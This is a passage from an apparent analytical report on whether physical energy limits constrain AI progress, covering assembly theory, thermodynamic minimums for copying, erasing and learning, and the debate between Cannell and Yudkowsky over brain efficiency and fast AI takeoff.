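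Gagrani and Baum (2025) looked at energy directly in *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life*. They defined a molecule's complexity as the minimum number of reactions needed to make it, which is close to an assembly index. They modelled chains that grow and shrink by one unit at a time while the surroundings supply fresh units. With some physically possible reaction rates, the mixture tended to move towards longer chains. It needed the outside supply as a source of free energy, without which it would have settled into equilibrium. But they found that neither the rate at which a system produces entropy nor its thermodynamic efficiency directly determines whether it can evolve.

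### How complex things can get by chance

Cronin and Walker's threshold theorem concerns the highest assembly index that could turn up without selection. They imagine a stock of $N_T$ objects and suppose that each joining step opens up $b$ further possibilities, among which the stock spreads evenly. After $d$ steps, the expected number of copies of any particular object is

$$n(d) = \frac{N_T}{(1+b)^{d+1}}$$

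If an instrument needs at least $M$ copies to detect an object, setting $n(d)$ equal to $M$ and solving for $d$ gives the threshold:

$$a_M=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(N_T/M)}{\ln(1+b)}\right\rfloor-1$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The highest index found in non-living samples of about a thousandth of a mole was 13. Cronin and Walker chose $b$ to be about 12 so that the formula would give 13 for a thousandth of a mole, so the theorem doesn't predict that number.

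With $b = 12$, each further step without selection needs 13 times as much material, so a thousandfold increase in material adds only 2.7 steps on average. The table applies the formula to increasingly large stocks of material, using Cronin and Walker's rounded counts of objects (own arithmetic).

| Stock of material | Objects | Highest index with 10,000 copies | Highest index with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
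| A thousandth of a mole | 10²⁰ | 13 | 16 |
| One mole | 10²³ | 16 | 19 |
| 1,000 moles | 10²⁶ | 18 | 22 |
| As many objects as atoms in the Earth | 10⁵⁰ | 40 | 43 |
| As many objects as atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 67 | 70 |

Some of the paper's figures don't match its formula. Cronin and Walker give a threshold of about 16 for 1,000 moles, but the formula gives 18, or 19 with an exact count of the molecules in a mole. Their appendix doesn't explain the gap. The formula does give 16 for one mole, or 1,000 millimoles, so they may have mixed up the units. Their single-copy figures of 20, 44 and 71 are each one higher than the formula gives, as if they had left out the final subtraction. These discrepancies don't affect the argument, because the threshold rises very slowly either way.

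A bigger difficulty is that the model does not, on its own, support Cronin and Walker's claim that Taxol cannot form outside an evolutionary lineage. With $b = 12$ and an Earth-sized stock, the formula allows about 2 × 10²³ copies of an object with Taxol's index of 23 to form without selection (own arithmetic). They anticipate this objection, arguing that the true threshold is lower because the number of possibilities in reality increases as molecules become more complex, and because the stock would contain far fewer molecules than atoms. This is plausible, but it means that their claim about Taxol depends on facts about chemistry that the theorem leaves out.

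The assumption that matter spreads evenly is also doubtful, because real chemistry strongly favours some products over others. Cronin and Walker allow for random biases of this kind in chemistry without selection. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) defines selection so broadly that it includes simple differences in reaction rates. This definition would make it hard to refute the claim that complex objects need selection, because any process that makes many copies of one molecule must favour it somehow.

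Minerals are the best-known proposed counterexample. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated the assembly index of the unit cell, the small pattern that repeats throughout a crystal. Siebert and colleagues report that some natural minerals scored above the threshold of 15, which Hazen's group took as evidence against using the theory to detect life. Kempes and colleagues answer that the calculation used idealised cells, whereas real crystals have defects and so don't contain identical copies. Siebert and colleagues add that the threshold came from experiments on organic molecules and that minerals would need their own.

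This answer preserves the result for molecules but makes the theory harder to apply elsewhere. If minerals need a new threshold, so does software, and neither 13 nor 15 is relevant to how complex an AI system can become.

### Is the assembly index just compression?

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his collaborators think the theory repackages old ideas. A program that makes ZIP files also looks for repetition, and could save space in "abracadabra" by replacing the second "abra" with a reference to the first. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.874 between the assembly index and a standard compression method called LZW. It also reports that such methods separate organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index does, and argues that the index's success is due to the length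 of the molecules.

Kempes and colleagues offer counterexamples. The strings "zbzbzc" and "zzzbbc" contain the same letters in the same numbers, so any measure based only on letter frequencies gives them the same score, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5. A run of 1,024 identical letters has an index of 10, while LZW takes about 45 steps to reach it (this report's calculation from their formulas). They also shuffled a 16-letter string in 10,000 ways, which kept the length constant, and found a correlation of only 0.25 between the index and LZW.

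Ozelim and colleagues argue that tests on short strings are misleading because the two measures converge as strings get longer. The counterexamples do show that the measures differ, but measures that differ on short strings could still converge on long ones. Kempes and colleagues concede that the index may be mathematically equivalent to some form of *optimal* compression, which finds the shortest possible result however long the search takes. They think this wouldn't matter, because they are interested in what the index reveals about how molecules formed. They respond to the charge about length by saying that the index is only weakly correlated with molecular weight, and even more weakly for heavier molecules.

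The resemblance to compression does matter for AI. Random data hardly compress, so a file of random numbers has a very high assembly index for its length. A million copies of that file would score about as high on the assembly equation as a million copies of a trained AI model of the same size. Kempes and colleagues say they deliberately left function out of the theory because nobody can list in advance everything an object might be used for. That is reasonable for detecting life on another planet, but it means that a limit on assembly, even if someone proved one, would not automatically limit what an AI system can do.

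### What memory changes

The theory is more useful for explaining why the same amount of energy can produce very different amounts of progress. Suppose an engineer has to make ten design choices, with 13 options for each, and only one combination works. If she can test only complete designs, she may need 13¹⁰ trials, or about 138 billion. If she can test each choice separately and keep what works, she needs at most 130. If she can test choices only in pairs, she needs at most 845.

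If she had a thousand times as much energy, and every trial used the same amount, she could handle two or three more choices by testing only complete designs. She could handle 10,000 choices instead of ten if she tested one choice at a time (own arithmetic throughout). An AI developer is usually between these two cases, because some improvements can be tested alone and others work only in combination.

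According to Cronin and Walker, an object can serve as memory only if it lasts longer than the usual wait before something reuses it. If it does, later objects can build on it. Otherwise, the full work of discovery has to be repeated each time. They describe the result as a ratchet, because each object that lasts brings more complex ones within reach. The ratchet can also slip back when objects die out.

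AI research has plenty of memory, because developers save their models and code, publish some of their methods, and run tests to decide what to keep. So the threshold for unselected matter doesn't apply to them, although a developer with poor tests could move closer to it.

Memory makes discovery easier, but production still takes energy, and the assembly index is a poor guide to how much. A chain of 1,024 identical units has an index of 10 because each step can double the length of the chain. Making an actual molecule of that kind, however, requires forming all 1,023 links between its units. The energy needed therefore depends on the molecule's size as well as its index.

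### What an energy limit would need

Neither *The Physics of Causation* nor the 2023 paper derives a limit on complexity from energy flow. Cronin and Walker calculate that entropy falls by 3.8 kilojoules per kelvin when a mole of Taxol forms in their example. At room temperature, the process would have to release at least 1,100 kilojoules of heat to offset this (own arithmetic). But that requirement comes from the second law of thermodynamics and doesn't depend on Taxol's assembly index.

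An energy limit can still be constructed if one adds three premises: that every joining step uses some minimum energy, that objects decay and have to be rebuilt, and that the power supply is fixed. Suppose that making one copy takes $s$ physical joins at $\varepsilon$ joules each, and that $n$ copies exist, each lasting $\tau$ seconds on average. Replacing them as they decay takes a power of at least $ns\varepsilon/\tau$. With a supply of $P$ watts, therefore,

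$$s \le \frac{P\,\tau}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

With invented values of 100 watts, 1,000 copies, a lifetime of 1,000 seconds and one joule per join, no object in the system could have more than 100 joins, however long the system ran. A similar limit applies to living cells. Cronin and Walker note that ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, have existed for billions of years only because cells keep making new ones.

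All three premises are necessary. If joins could use arbitrarily little energy, or if objects lasted forever, complexity could keep growing on a constant energy supply. If the supply grew, the limit on complexity would rise too.

Software fits the first premise badly. Computers need energy to overwrite memory, but building a program doesn't take a fixed amount for each useful step. A program can store a routine once and call it a thousand times, and it can produce long, intricate outputs from short instructions. Kempes and colleagues give the example of a chain molecule whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short program can calculate those digits, but before life existed there was no computer to run it, so the chain would have been about as hard to form as a random one. AI developers do have computers, so the number of joins in an AI system's output is a poor guide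 to the energy needed to produce it.

The premise about decay is even weaker. A trained model can sit on an unplugged disk for years, and copying it to a new disk takes far less energy than training it again. Developers do have to keep spending energy to update models, because a model trained two years ago has no information about events since then. But the amount of energy depends on how much has changed and how efficiently they can update the model, so it need not grow in proportion to everything the model can do.

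A better argument for decay starts from the machinery around the software. Cronin and Walker point out that even a pencil depends on technology spread over several continents. An AI model likewise depends on chip factories, data centres and power stations, all of which wear out and take energy to maintain. If the energy supply fell too low to maintain them, AI could lose capability. But maintaining a data centre takes about as much energy whether the model running there is good or bad. So this argument implies a minimum power needed to keep AI going, but it doesn't show that better AI needs more.

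A fixed power supply is an assumption about economics and engineering, and power for AI has been growing. Even if that growth stopped, a better model could replace an old one without violating any of these premises, as long as it used no more power.

### What Cronin and Walker say about AI

Cronin and Walker regard technology as a continuation of life. They name the emergence of life from geochemistry and of technology from biology as the two most significant transitions in the Earth's evolution. They cite Walker's 2023 *Noema* essay, *AI Is Life*, whose title sums up her view. In their view, AI systems belong to the same chain of selection and reuse that produced cells and people.

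They also argue that no single closed algorithm can predict which new objects will arise and matter in an evolving system, because the list of possible objects keeps changing. An algorithm can reproduce a stretch of the system's history, they write, but only once it has happened. AI, which runs on algorithms, could still create something truly new, because creating something doesn't require predicting it. Evolution produces new things that biologists can't predict. An AI system could likewise try out designs in the world, keep those that work and build on them without having foreseen them.

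Such a system would carry out selection in Cronin and Walker's broad sense. How fast it improved would then depend heavily on how well it distinguished good ideas from bad ones and how much energy each test took.

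## The least energy that copying, computing and learning can use

Physicists have used the second law of thermodynamics to calculate the least energy that copying, erasing memory and learning must dissipate, whatever machinery carries them out. These results are the best basis for an energy ceiling on AI because, unlike Chaisson's curve and assembly theory, they give a minimum energy in joules, although that minimum is extremely small.

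Physicists usually give such amounts in units of $kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, $kT$ is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one air molecule's random motion.

### The cost of making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower bound on the heat that anything releases when it copies itself. He started from the principle that the more strongly a process favours one direction over the reverse, the more entropy it must produce. A process that happens 1,000 times as often as its exact reverse must dissipate at least $\ln(1{,}000)\,kT$, or about $6.9\,kT$, each time.

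England applied this to a population whose members each make copies at a rate $g$ and turn back into their ingredients at a rate $\delta$. In a short time, the chance of a copying event is proportional to $g$ and the chance of its reversal to $\delta$, so

$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $\Delta s_{\text{tot}}$ is the total entropy produced per copy, in the system and its surroundings. Multiplying it by $kT$ gives the energy dissipated. The derivation assumes that the surroundings stay at a constant temperature and that a decaying copy reverts to exactly the ingredients it came from.

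Suppose something copies itself once an hour and takes 10,000 years to revert. The ratio of the rates is about 88 million, and its natural logarithm is 18.3, so each copy must dissipate at least 18 $kT$, or 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A cell gets slightly more than that from one molecule of ATP. Copying 1,000 times as fast with the same decay rate would raise the minimum to only 25 $kT$ per copy. The minimum power would rise about 1,400-fold, because there would be 1,000 times as many copies per hour and each would need more energy (own arithmetic).

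The bound implies that durable things take more energy to copy than fragile ones. England compares a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour with an imaginary DNA version. RNA breaks down in water with a half-life of about four years, and DNA with one of about 30 million years. The formula gives a minimum of about 10 $kT$ for each link in the RNA and 26 $kT$ for each link in the DNA. The reaction that forms each link releases only about 17 $kT$ (own conversion), so England concludes that the DNA version could not copy itself that fast using this reaction. Yet DNA in living cells grows by about 1,000 letters per second. England explains that this is possible because the copying enzyme is clamped to the strand and would speed up the reverse reaction too.

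He also estimated the minimum heat that the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes, must release when it divides. The estimate requires the chance that a bacterium would turn back into food. Nobody has observed this, so he used the chance that all of its 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, would break by themselves. On this estimate, the bacterium releases less than six times the minimum heat. An earlier version of the paper, England (2012), put it at less than three times, so the result depends a good deal on how one models the reversal.

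Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that *E. coli* is near a speed limit. England points out that the second law bounds only the ratio of $g$ to $\delta$, so it would allow arbitrarily fast growth with the same heat released per copy if decay sped up in proportion. He expects the speeds of particular chemical reactions to limit growth much more tightly.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, makes a more basic objection. Take a molecule that copies itself by turning an ingredient into a second molecule of its own kind. The exact reverse of this reaction requires two copies to meet, which happens more often per copy as the population grows, so $\delta$ can't be a fixed rate. If $\delta$ is treated as fixed, the minimum energy needed to make a copy increases by $kT$ times the natural logarithm of the population. The 18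 $kT$ in the example would become 32 $kT$ with a million copies (own arithmetic) and would keep rising without limit as the population grew, which makes no sense for a molecule that takes a finite amount of energy to build. Copies could also fall apart without meeting another, but if that were the main way they disappeared, thermodynamics would require new ones to appear mainly by spontaneous assembly, and the molecule would not really be copying itself.

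This contradiction doesn't arise for most real replicators, because they decay into waste rather than into their original ingredients. Decay is then a separate process, and its rate puts no limit on the energy that copying uses. England used the rate of breakdown in place of the rate of reversal, assuming that reversal is slower. Kolchinsky replies that it need not be. When pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying RNA, is plentiful, experimenters have seen the copying reaction run backwards at about a minute per letter, whereas England's figure for breakdown is four years. Even where the assumption holds, the resulting minimum can be too low to be useful. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 1 in 2,000 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 $kT$ for a division that dissipates about 3.3 × 10¹¹ $kT$.

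This seems to me decisive against using England's formula as a general law of growth.

The 18 $kT$ in the example is a minimum only if 10,000 years is how long a copy takes to turn back into its ingredients, not how long it lasts before it wears out. The underlying relation between irreversibility and entropy still holds despite the criticism. Kolchinsky uses it himself, and *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives it again from deterministic instead of random dynamics.

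An AI model is copied by setting the states of memory cells, and for that the relevant limit is Landauer's.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves one, which lowers the cell's entropy by $k\ln 2$. The second law forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

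$$Q \ge kT\ln 2$$

At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The principle assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely and that nothing else records which one the cell held. If the cell holds 0 nine times out of ten, it contains only 0.47 bits of information, and the minimum falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum is also proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin it is a hundredth of its value at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator that moves the heat to room temperature needs 99 joules of work for every joule it removes. The total is then the same as without cooling (own arithmetic), so running a computer cold lowers the minimum energy only if its surroundings are cold too.

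It took half a century to test the principle directly because the heat involved is so small. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a glass bead, about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in water. The bead could sit in either of two neighbouring traps, which served as 0 and 1. They erased the bit by lowering the barrier between the traps, pushing the bead to one side and raising the barrier again. The average heat released approached $kT\ln 2$ as they erased the bit more slowly. Two years later, Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer did a similar experiment, but also moved the particle in much the same way without reducing the number of possible states. In that case, the work needed could be recovered, so the unavoidable work came from erasing the bit and not from moving the particle. Single erasures sometimes took less energy than the limit, which applies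 to the average.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and ordinary computers erase constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. With random inputs, the gate reduces two bits of information to 0.81, so discarding the inputs must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat (own arithmetic).

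Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in the 1970s that a computer doesn't have to work like this. It can use gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One such gate leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1, and applying it twice restores both bits. A computer built this way can record every intermediate step, copy the final answer into blank memory and then run the calculation backwards. This returns the record to its original blank state without erasing anything, and only the answer has to remain. In this simple version, the calculation takes about twice as many steps and needs much more memory.

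The number of operations in a computation therefore doesn't determine its minimum energy, which is a serious problem for any attempt to derive a limit on AI from Landauer's principle. Sandberg notes that computers still need energy to correct bits flipped by noise, because this means erasing the wrong values, and to format new memory before use. Quantum computers must also have their memory prepared at the start, even though their basic operations are reversible.

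Reversible computing also has to be slow to save much energy. In many designs, the heat released per operation is proportional to the machine's speed. If an operator replaces one reversible machine with 100 identical ones, each running at a tenth of the speed, each operation releases a tenth of the heat. The 100 machines together perform ten times as many operations per second, so total power is unchanged (own arithmetic). With a fixed power supply, the operator could therefore keep increasing the total rate of computation by adding machines and slowing each one down, until they could not build or maintain any more.

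### What learning costs

A learner has to change its memory, so physicists have asked whether learning has a minimum cost of its own. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a single artificial neuron that learns to answer yes or no to a fixed set of inputs. The neuron's weights, which play the role of a language model's parameters, jitter at random because of heat. A learning rule pushes them towards values that give the right answers. Goldt and Seifert measured what the neuron had learned by how much its answers reduced the uncertainty about the true ones. They proved that this information, $I$, obeys

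$$I \le \Delta S + \frac{Q}{kT}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the increase in the entropy of the weights (in units of $k$), $Q$ is the heat they release, and one bit counts as $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

In the simplest example, one weight learns one answer, which is at most one bit. The weight has to move far enough from its starting point to stand out from its own jitter. If a sudden push moves it three times as far as it typically jitters, the push releases 4.5 $kT$ of heat. If the same push builds up over ten times the weight's natural settling time, the heat falls to about 0.8 $kT$, and over a hundred times that period it falls to about 0.09 $kT$ (own arithmetic from the paper's formula). Learning is most efficient when the push is strong and slow. In larger neurons trained by a simple rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire together, efficiency stayed below the theoretical maximum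 even when learning was infinitely slow, partly because the rule doesn't use all the information in the examples.

The theorem covers any number of weights and examples, but not learning rules that depend on the neuron's own noisy outputs. It also treats each weight as a physical object that heat moves at random. A weight in an AI chip is a number stored in many transistors, which use far more energy to hold it steady.

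Takahashi and Hayashi extend the result from right answers to knowledge of the world. Suppose an environment has some hidden structure, such as the layout of a maze, and the learner sees only data that the structure produces. What the learner newly knows about the maze can't exceed what it has newly stored about the data, because the data are its only source. Combining this with a version of Goldt and Seifert's inequality gives

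$$\Delta I \le \frac{Q}{kT\ln 2} + \frac{\Delta S}{k\ln 2}$$

with $\Delta I$ in bits and $\Delta S$ now in joules per kelvin. If the learner reuses its memory over and over, the entropy of that memory can't keep rising, so on average the last term is zero. Each bit learned then releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, the same as Landauer's minimum for erasing one. A joule can buy at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of knowledge at room temperature, and a gigawatt can buy at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

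Takahashi and Hayashi propose a similar yardstick for acting on the world. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control. They suggest that control takes energy on the order of $kT\ln 2$ per bit when the agent acts repeatedly, and that learning and acting have to share the same energy budget. They present this as a conceptual yardstick that depends on simplifying assumptions, so it is weaker than the bound on learning.

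### Why blank memory has to count

The bound on learning holds only if we count the energy needed to prepare the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show this with a counterexample. A learner receives a memory whose bits are all 0 and has to store a pattern, say 1011. For each 1 in the pattern, it flips the matching bit of memory, using the reversible gate described above. The memory changes from 0000 to 1011, and the learner has acquired four bits of knowledge. No information has been erased, so if the learner works slowly enough, the heat released can be arbitrarily close to zero, even for a trillion bits.

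This is consistent with the more general inequality. The memory began in a known state and ended in one that depends on an unpredictable pattern, so its entropy rose by exactly enough for the inequality to allow four bits of learning. Learning therefore uses up blank memory, and the learner has to blank it again before learning something else. It could do so without having to release heat by repeating the same flips, but only while it still has the original pattern. Otherwise it must erase the four bits and release at least $4kT\ln 2$ of heat.

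Counting only the heat released during learning would therefore suggest that learning takes no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi avoid this mistake by including the preparation of memory in the system. The counterexample also shows that a learner with a large stock of blank memory could learn for a while on almost no power, though someone must have spent energy earlier to blank that memory.

The bound is stated in terms of information, and Takahashi and Hayashi accept that knowing more about an environment doesn't guarantee success in it. Elija Perrier's *Watts-per-Intelligence* (2025) tries to connect energy to performance more directly. Takahashi and Hayashi say it uses Landauer's principle to do this but doesn't separate learning from control. This approach can give a minimum energy for a task only if we know how many bits the task forces a system to erase. That number is hard to determine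 because a cleverly designed reversible computer might erase far fewer bits than an ordinary one.

### How far AI training is from the minimum

Training a model with a trillion 16-bit weights might take 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule, that would use about 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 139 gigawatt-hours. The thermodynamic minimum depends on which erasures are necessary, as the table shows (own arithmetic, at room temperature).

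| What has to be erased | Minimum energy | Actual energy divided by minimum | Doublings of efficiency to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight, once | 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules | 10²² | 73 |
| Each weight, a million times | 0.05 joules | 10¹⁶ | 53 |
| 1,000 bits in every operation | 1.4 × 10⁹ joules | 350,000 | 18 |

The top row describes an ideal reversible computer that carries out the whole training run, copies the finished weights into memory and then undoes everything else. The minimum energy for this would lift an apple about 50 millionths of a millimetre. In the middle row, the computer still does its arithmetic reversibly but erases the old weights each time it updates them. The minimum energy would then lift the apple about five centimetres.

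The bottom row is closer to how chips work now, since the circuits that multiply and add constantly discard intermediate results. The 1,000 bits is an assumption, and the gap shrinks or grows in proportion to it. Sandberg extrapolated from a past trend in which computers' energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, and expected them to reach Landauer's limit around 2048. At that pace, 18 doublings would take about 29 years (own arithmetic). Developers could still make progress after reaching the limit by finding methods that need fewer operations or erase fewer bits.

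Takahashi and Hayashi also compared two versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger version predicted a standard set of test passages better, saving about 0.45 bits per token. Over a billion tokens, this comes to 450 million bits, and training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more. The gain was therefore about 0.1 bits per extra joule, compared with a theoretical maximum of 3.5 × 10²⁰. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because testing on ten billion tokens would have produced ten times as many bits for the same training energy. The measure is better suited to comparing models. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns of today's training to algorithms and engineering losses, not to thermodynamic limits.

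The theorems establish a limit on how many bits per joule a system that reuses its memory can learn, so a self-improving AI can't keep raising this kind of efficiency forever. They don't imply that the limit is near, and they don't cap how much an AI could eventually learn on a fixed power supply.

### Speed and reliability

Someone who thinks energy limits AI progress can reply that these minimums are unrealistically low. Landauer's limit applies to a machine that works infinitely slowly, but useful computers must be fast and accurate. Takahashi and Hayashi agree that speed matters, and recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule.

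How much extra heat faster learning releases depends on the hardware. In Goldt and Seifert's example, the heat is roughly inversely proportional to the time the push takes, once that time is long compared with the weight's settling time. Learning in ten settling times instead of a hundred releases about nine times as much heat. A tiny electronic component can settle in far less than a billionth of a second, much faster than a glass bead in water, so a push that is too short for the bead may still give the component ample time.

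The energy needed for reliability is easier to estimate. To hold a bit steady, a memory cell or switch needs an energy barrier between its two states. The chance that heat knocks it over a barrier of height $E$ is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$ at each attempt. The training run in the bottom row of the table involves 5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures, so keeping the expected number of errors below one requires a barrier about 68 $kT$ high. If the machine turns all of that energy into heat at each erasure, it uses about 100 times Landauer's limit. The minimum for the run then rises to 1.4 × 10¹¹ joules, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 350,000 to about 3,500, or 12 doublings (own arithmetic).

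That is a far stronger case for a nearby limit than 10²² suggests, but that limit no longer follows from the second law alone. A machine can in principle recover most of the barrier energy instead of turning it into heat. Training could probably also work despite some errors, and accepting one in a million would lower the barrier to about 14 $kT$. A reversible computer with that error rate would have to get rid of about 21 bits of information per error about where its errors occurred. If it performed the same 5 × 10²⁹ bit operations, correcting the errors would release at least 30,000 joules (own arithmetic). This is far more than the 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules needed to write the weights, but less than a ten-billionth of what the training run uses.

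## The view that AI hardware is close to its practical energy limits

The thermodynamic minimum for training a model is tiny because it describes an ideal machine, which recovers nearly all the energy it puts into a signal. Real chips push electric charge along metal wires and lose almost all the energy this takes as heat. Some hardware researchers therefore expect efficiency to stop improving long before it reaches the ideal, perhaps within a few years. If they are right, AI developers will soon need more power or better algorithms for every further gain in effective compute.

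### The energy in switches and wires

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on AI and graphics chips, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He first notes that a switch using only the energy of Landauer's limit would give the wrong result about half the time, so useful circuits must use more energy per bit. He allows one electronvolt for a reliable bit, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 56 times Landauer's limit. A tenth of that is enough if the machine can correct frequent errors.

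Cannell estimates that a switch using one electronvolt fails about once in 10²⁵ operations, so a large chip would make about two errors a month. The usual formula for errors caused by heat, $e^{-E/kT}$, gives a failure rate of about one in 6 × 10¹⁶, or roughly a hundred errors a second. Reaching his error rate would take about 1.5 electronvolts (own arithmetic). This correction slightly helps his argument because it raises the minimum energy per operation.

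Cannell also estimates the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He divides the wire into segments about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with one electronvolt of energy, and assumes that a bit uses the same minimum energy in every segment. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or about 10 femtojoules with lower voltages and heavy error correction. An experimental chip he cites used 40.4 femtojoules, which is within that range. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this energy, because the signal still has to travel the same distance across the chip.

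For AI, the distance between memory and processor matters most. Suppose a model stores as much information as the brain, which Cannell puts at about 10¹⁵ bits, in memory three centimetres from the processor. Reading all of it once takes about 3,000 joules, so reading it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, stores the strength of a connection and also does the arithmetic with it. Only the nerve cells' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than synapses.

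Data centres can reduce the problem by reading the model's weights once and using them for many requests. Cannell imagines about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) that together hold one brain-sized model and run 1,000 copies of it. The 300 kilowatts divided among the copies is 300 watts each (this report's calculation). Cannell estimates the total at about one kilowatt or less per copy.

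### The brain as a benchmark

Cannell then applies the same method to the brain. His figures imply about a million kilometres of wiring, with each fibre carrying about ten bits per second. Moving those bits would take at least one watt, or a tenth of a watt if the brain tolerates errors.

The synapses need a similar amount. Cannell counts 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, each active about once every two seconds, and treats each activation as one to ten multiplications. The brain does these multiplications with varying quantities of electric charge instead of ones and zeros. Greater precision therefore takes much more energy, because a count of $N$ charged particles varies at random by about $\sqrt{N}$. To tell 256 levels apart (eight bits of precision), a synapse needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000 and allows a tenth of an electronvolt for each, so the brain's synapses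 need at least 0.16 to 1.6 watts (own arithmetic). He budgets ten watts for the whole brain and concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum for a machine of its size.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of eight bits. Removing one bit of precision cuts the number of particles needed to a quarter, so five-bit synapses would need about a sixty-fourth of the energy (own arithmetic). Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in one part of the brain at around five bits, but he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. That is true if the brain has many of them. He also notes that the figure of 100,000 matches estimates of how many charged particles cross a typical synapse. However, those estimates describe the brain, and a different design might need fewer.

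GPUs are nearly as close to the limit, according to Cannell. He writes that a 2021 GPU used a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, when one would be enough in principle. That suggests energy efficiency could improve a hundredfold, but he thinks the energy used in wires reduces the possible gain to about tenfold. He also cites a more pessimistic estimate that, by the end of today's transistor technology, engineers could fit 100 times as many transistors on a chip but energy efficiency would rise only about threefold from its 2021 level. A GPU with three trillion transistors would then draw an unmanageable ten kilowatts.

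### What follows for self-improving AI

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre to restore its ability to fire. On that estimate, an AI as efficient as the brain could still double its efficiency about 19 times (own arithmetic). If the brain is already near the limit, such an AI would have little to gain from better hardware. In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell specifies that he is arguing against a jump from one person's abilities to those of a civilisation within days or hours.

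Cannell reasons similarly about speed. An artificial brain built like the human one would draw about ten watts at the brain's own speed of roughly 1,000 steps per second. Running it 1,000 times as fast would take ten kilowatts, and a million times as fast would take ten megawatts. He adds that a brain-sized object giving off ten megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. That calculation assumes the object cools only by radiating heat. Engineers cool chips with air or liquid and can also spread them out, though this requires longer wires. Ten megawatts is 1 per cent of what a gigawatt data centre draws.

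Cannell thinks the world could run billions of human-level agents at a kilowatt each without dramatically increasing its power production, and up to a trillion if better hardware and software cut each one's power use to ten watts. His argument is about how much room for improvement remains once AI has matched people, not whether there is enough power to run it.

This view also assumes that hardware as efficient as the brain will arrive before AI as capable as a person. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted this and suggested assuming instead that algorithms as capable as the brain's come first. AI could then match people while using far more energy than they do, and most of the efficiency gains would still be to come.

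### Close to which limit?

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous physics writer DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's physics. DaemonicSigil argued that an ideal machine could recover most of the energy used to make a bit reliable, and that physics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers requires erasing at most the 16 input bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell's figure for a synapse is about 10,000 electronvolts, roughly 30,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

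Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. The brain can therefore be close to the limit for conventional computers and still be, as Yudkowsky thought, very far from the limit set by thermodynamics. Cannell doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical and says that hardly anyone works on them.

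After this concession, Cannell's remaining claim is about engineering, and its strength depends on the timescale. An AI could not invent a new kind of computer, build factories for it and install the new machines within days, so the claim is a reasonable objection to a takeoff that fast if the takeoff needs better hardware. The claim is much weaker when applied to the next 20 years.

Optical links can already save some of the energy used in wires, because light loses little energy with distance. Cannell mentions one that uses about five picojoules (5,000 femtojoules) per bit over any distance within a computer. He estimates that an electrical wire uses that much energy to carry a bit five centimetres, so over a metre the optical link would use a twentieth as much as the wire (own arithmetic). But light's wavelength is about 1,000 times too long for the short connections inside a chip, where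 Cannell thinks most of the energy goes.

### A bigger machine instead of a better one

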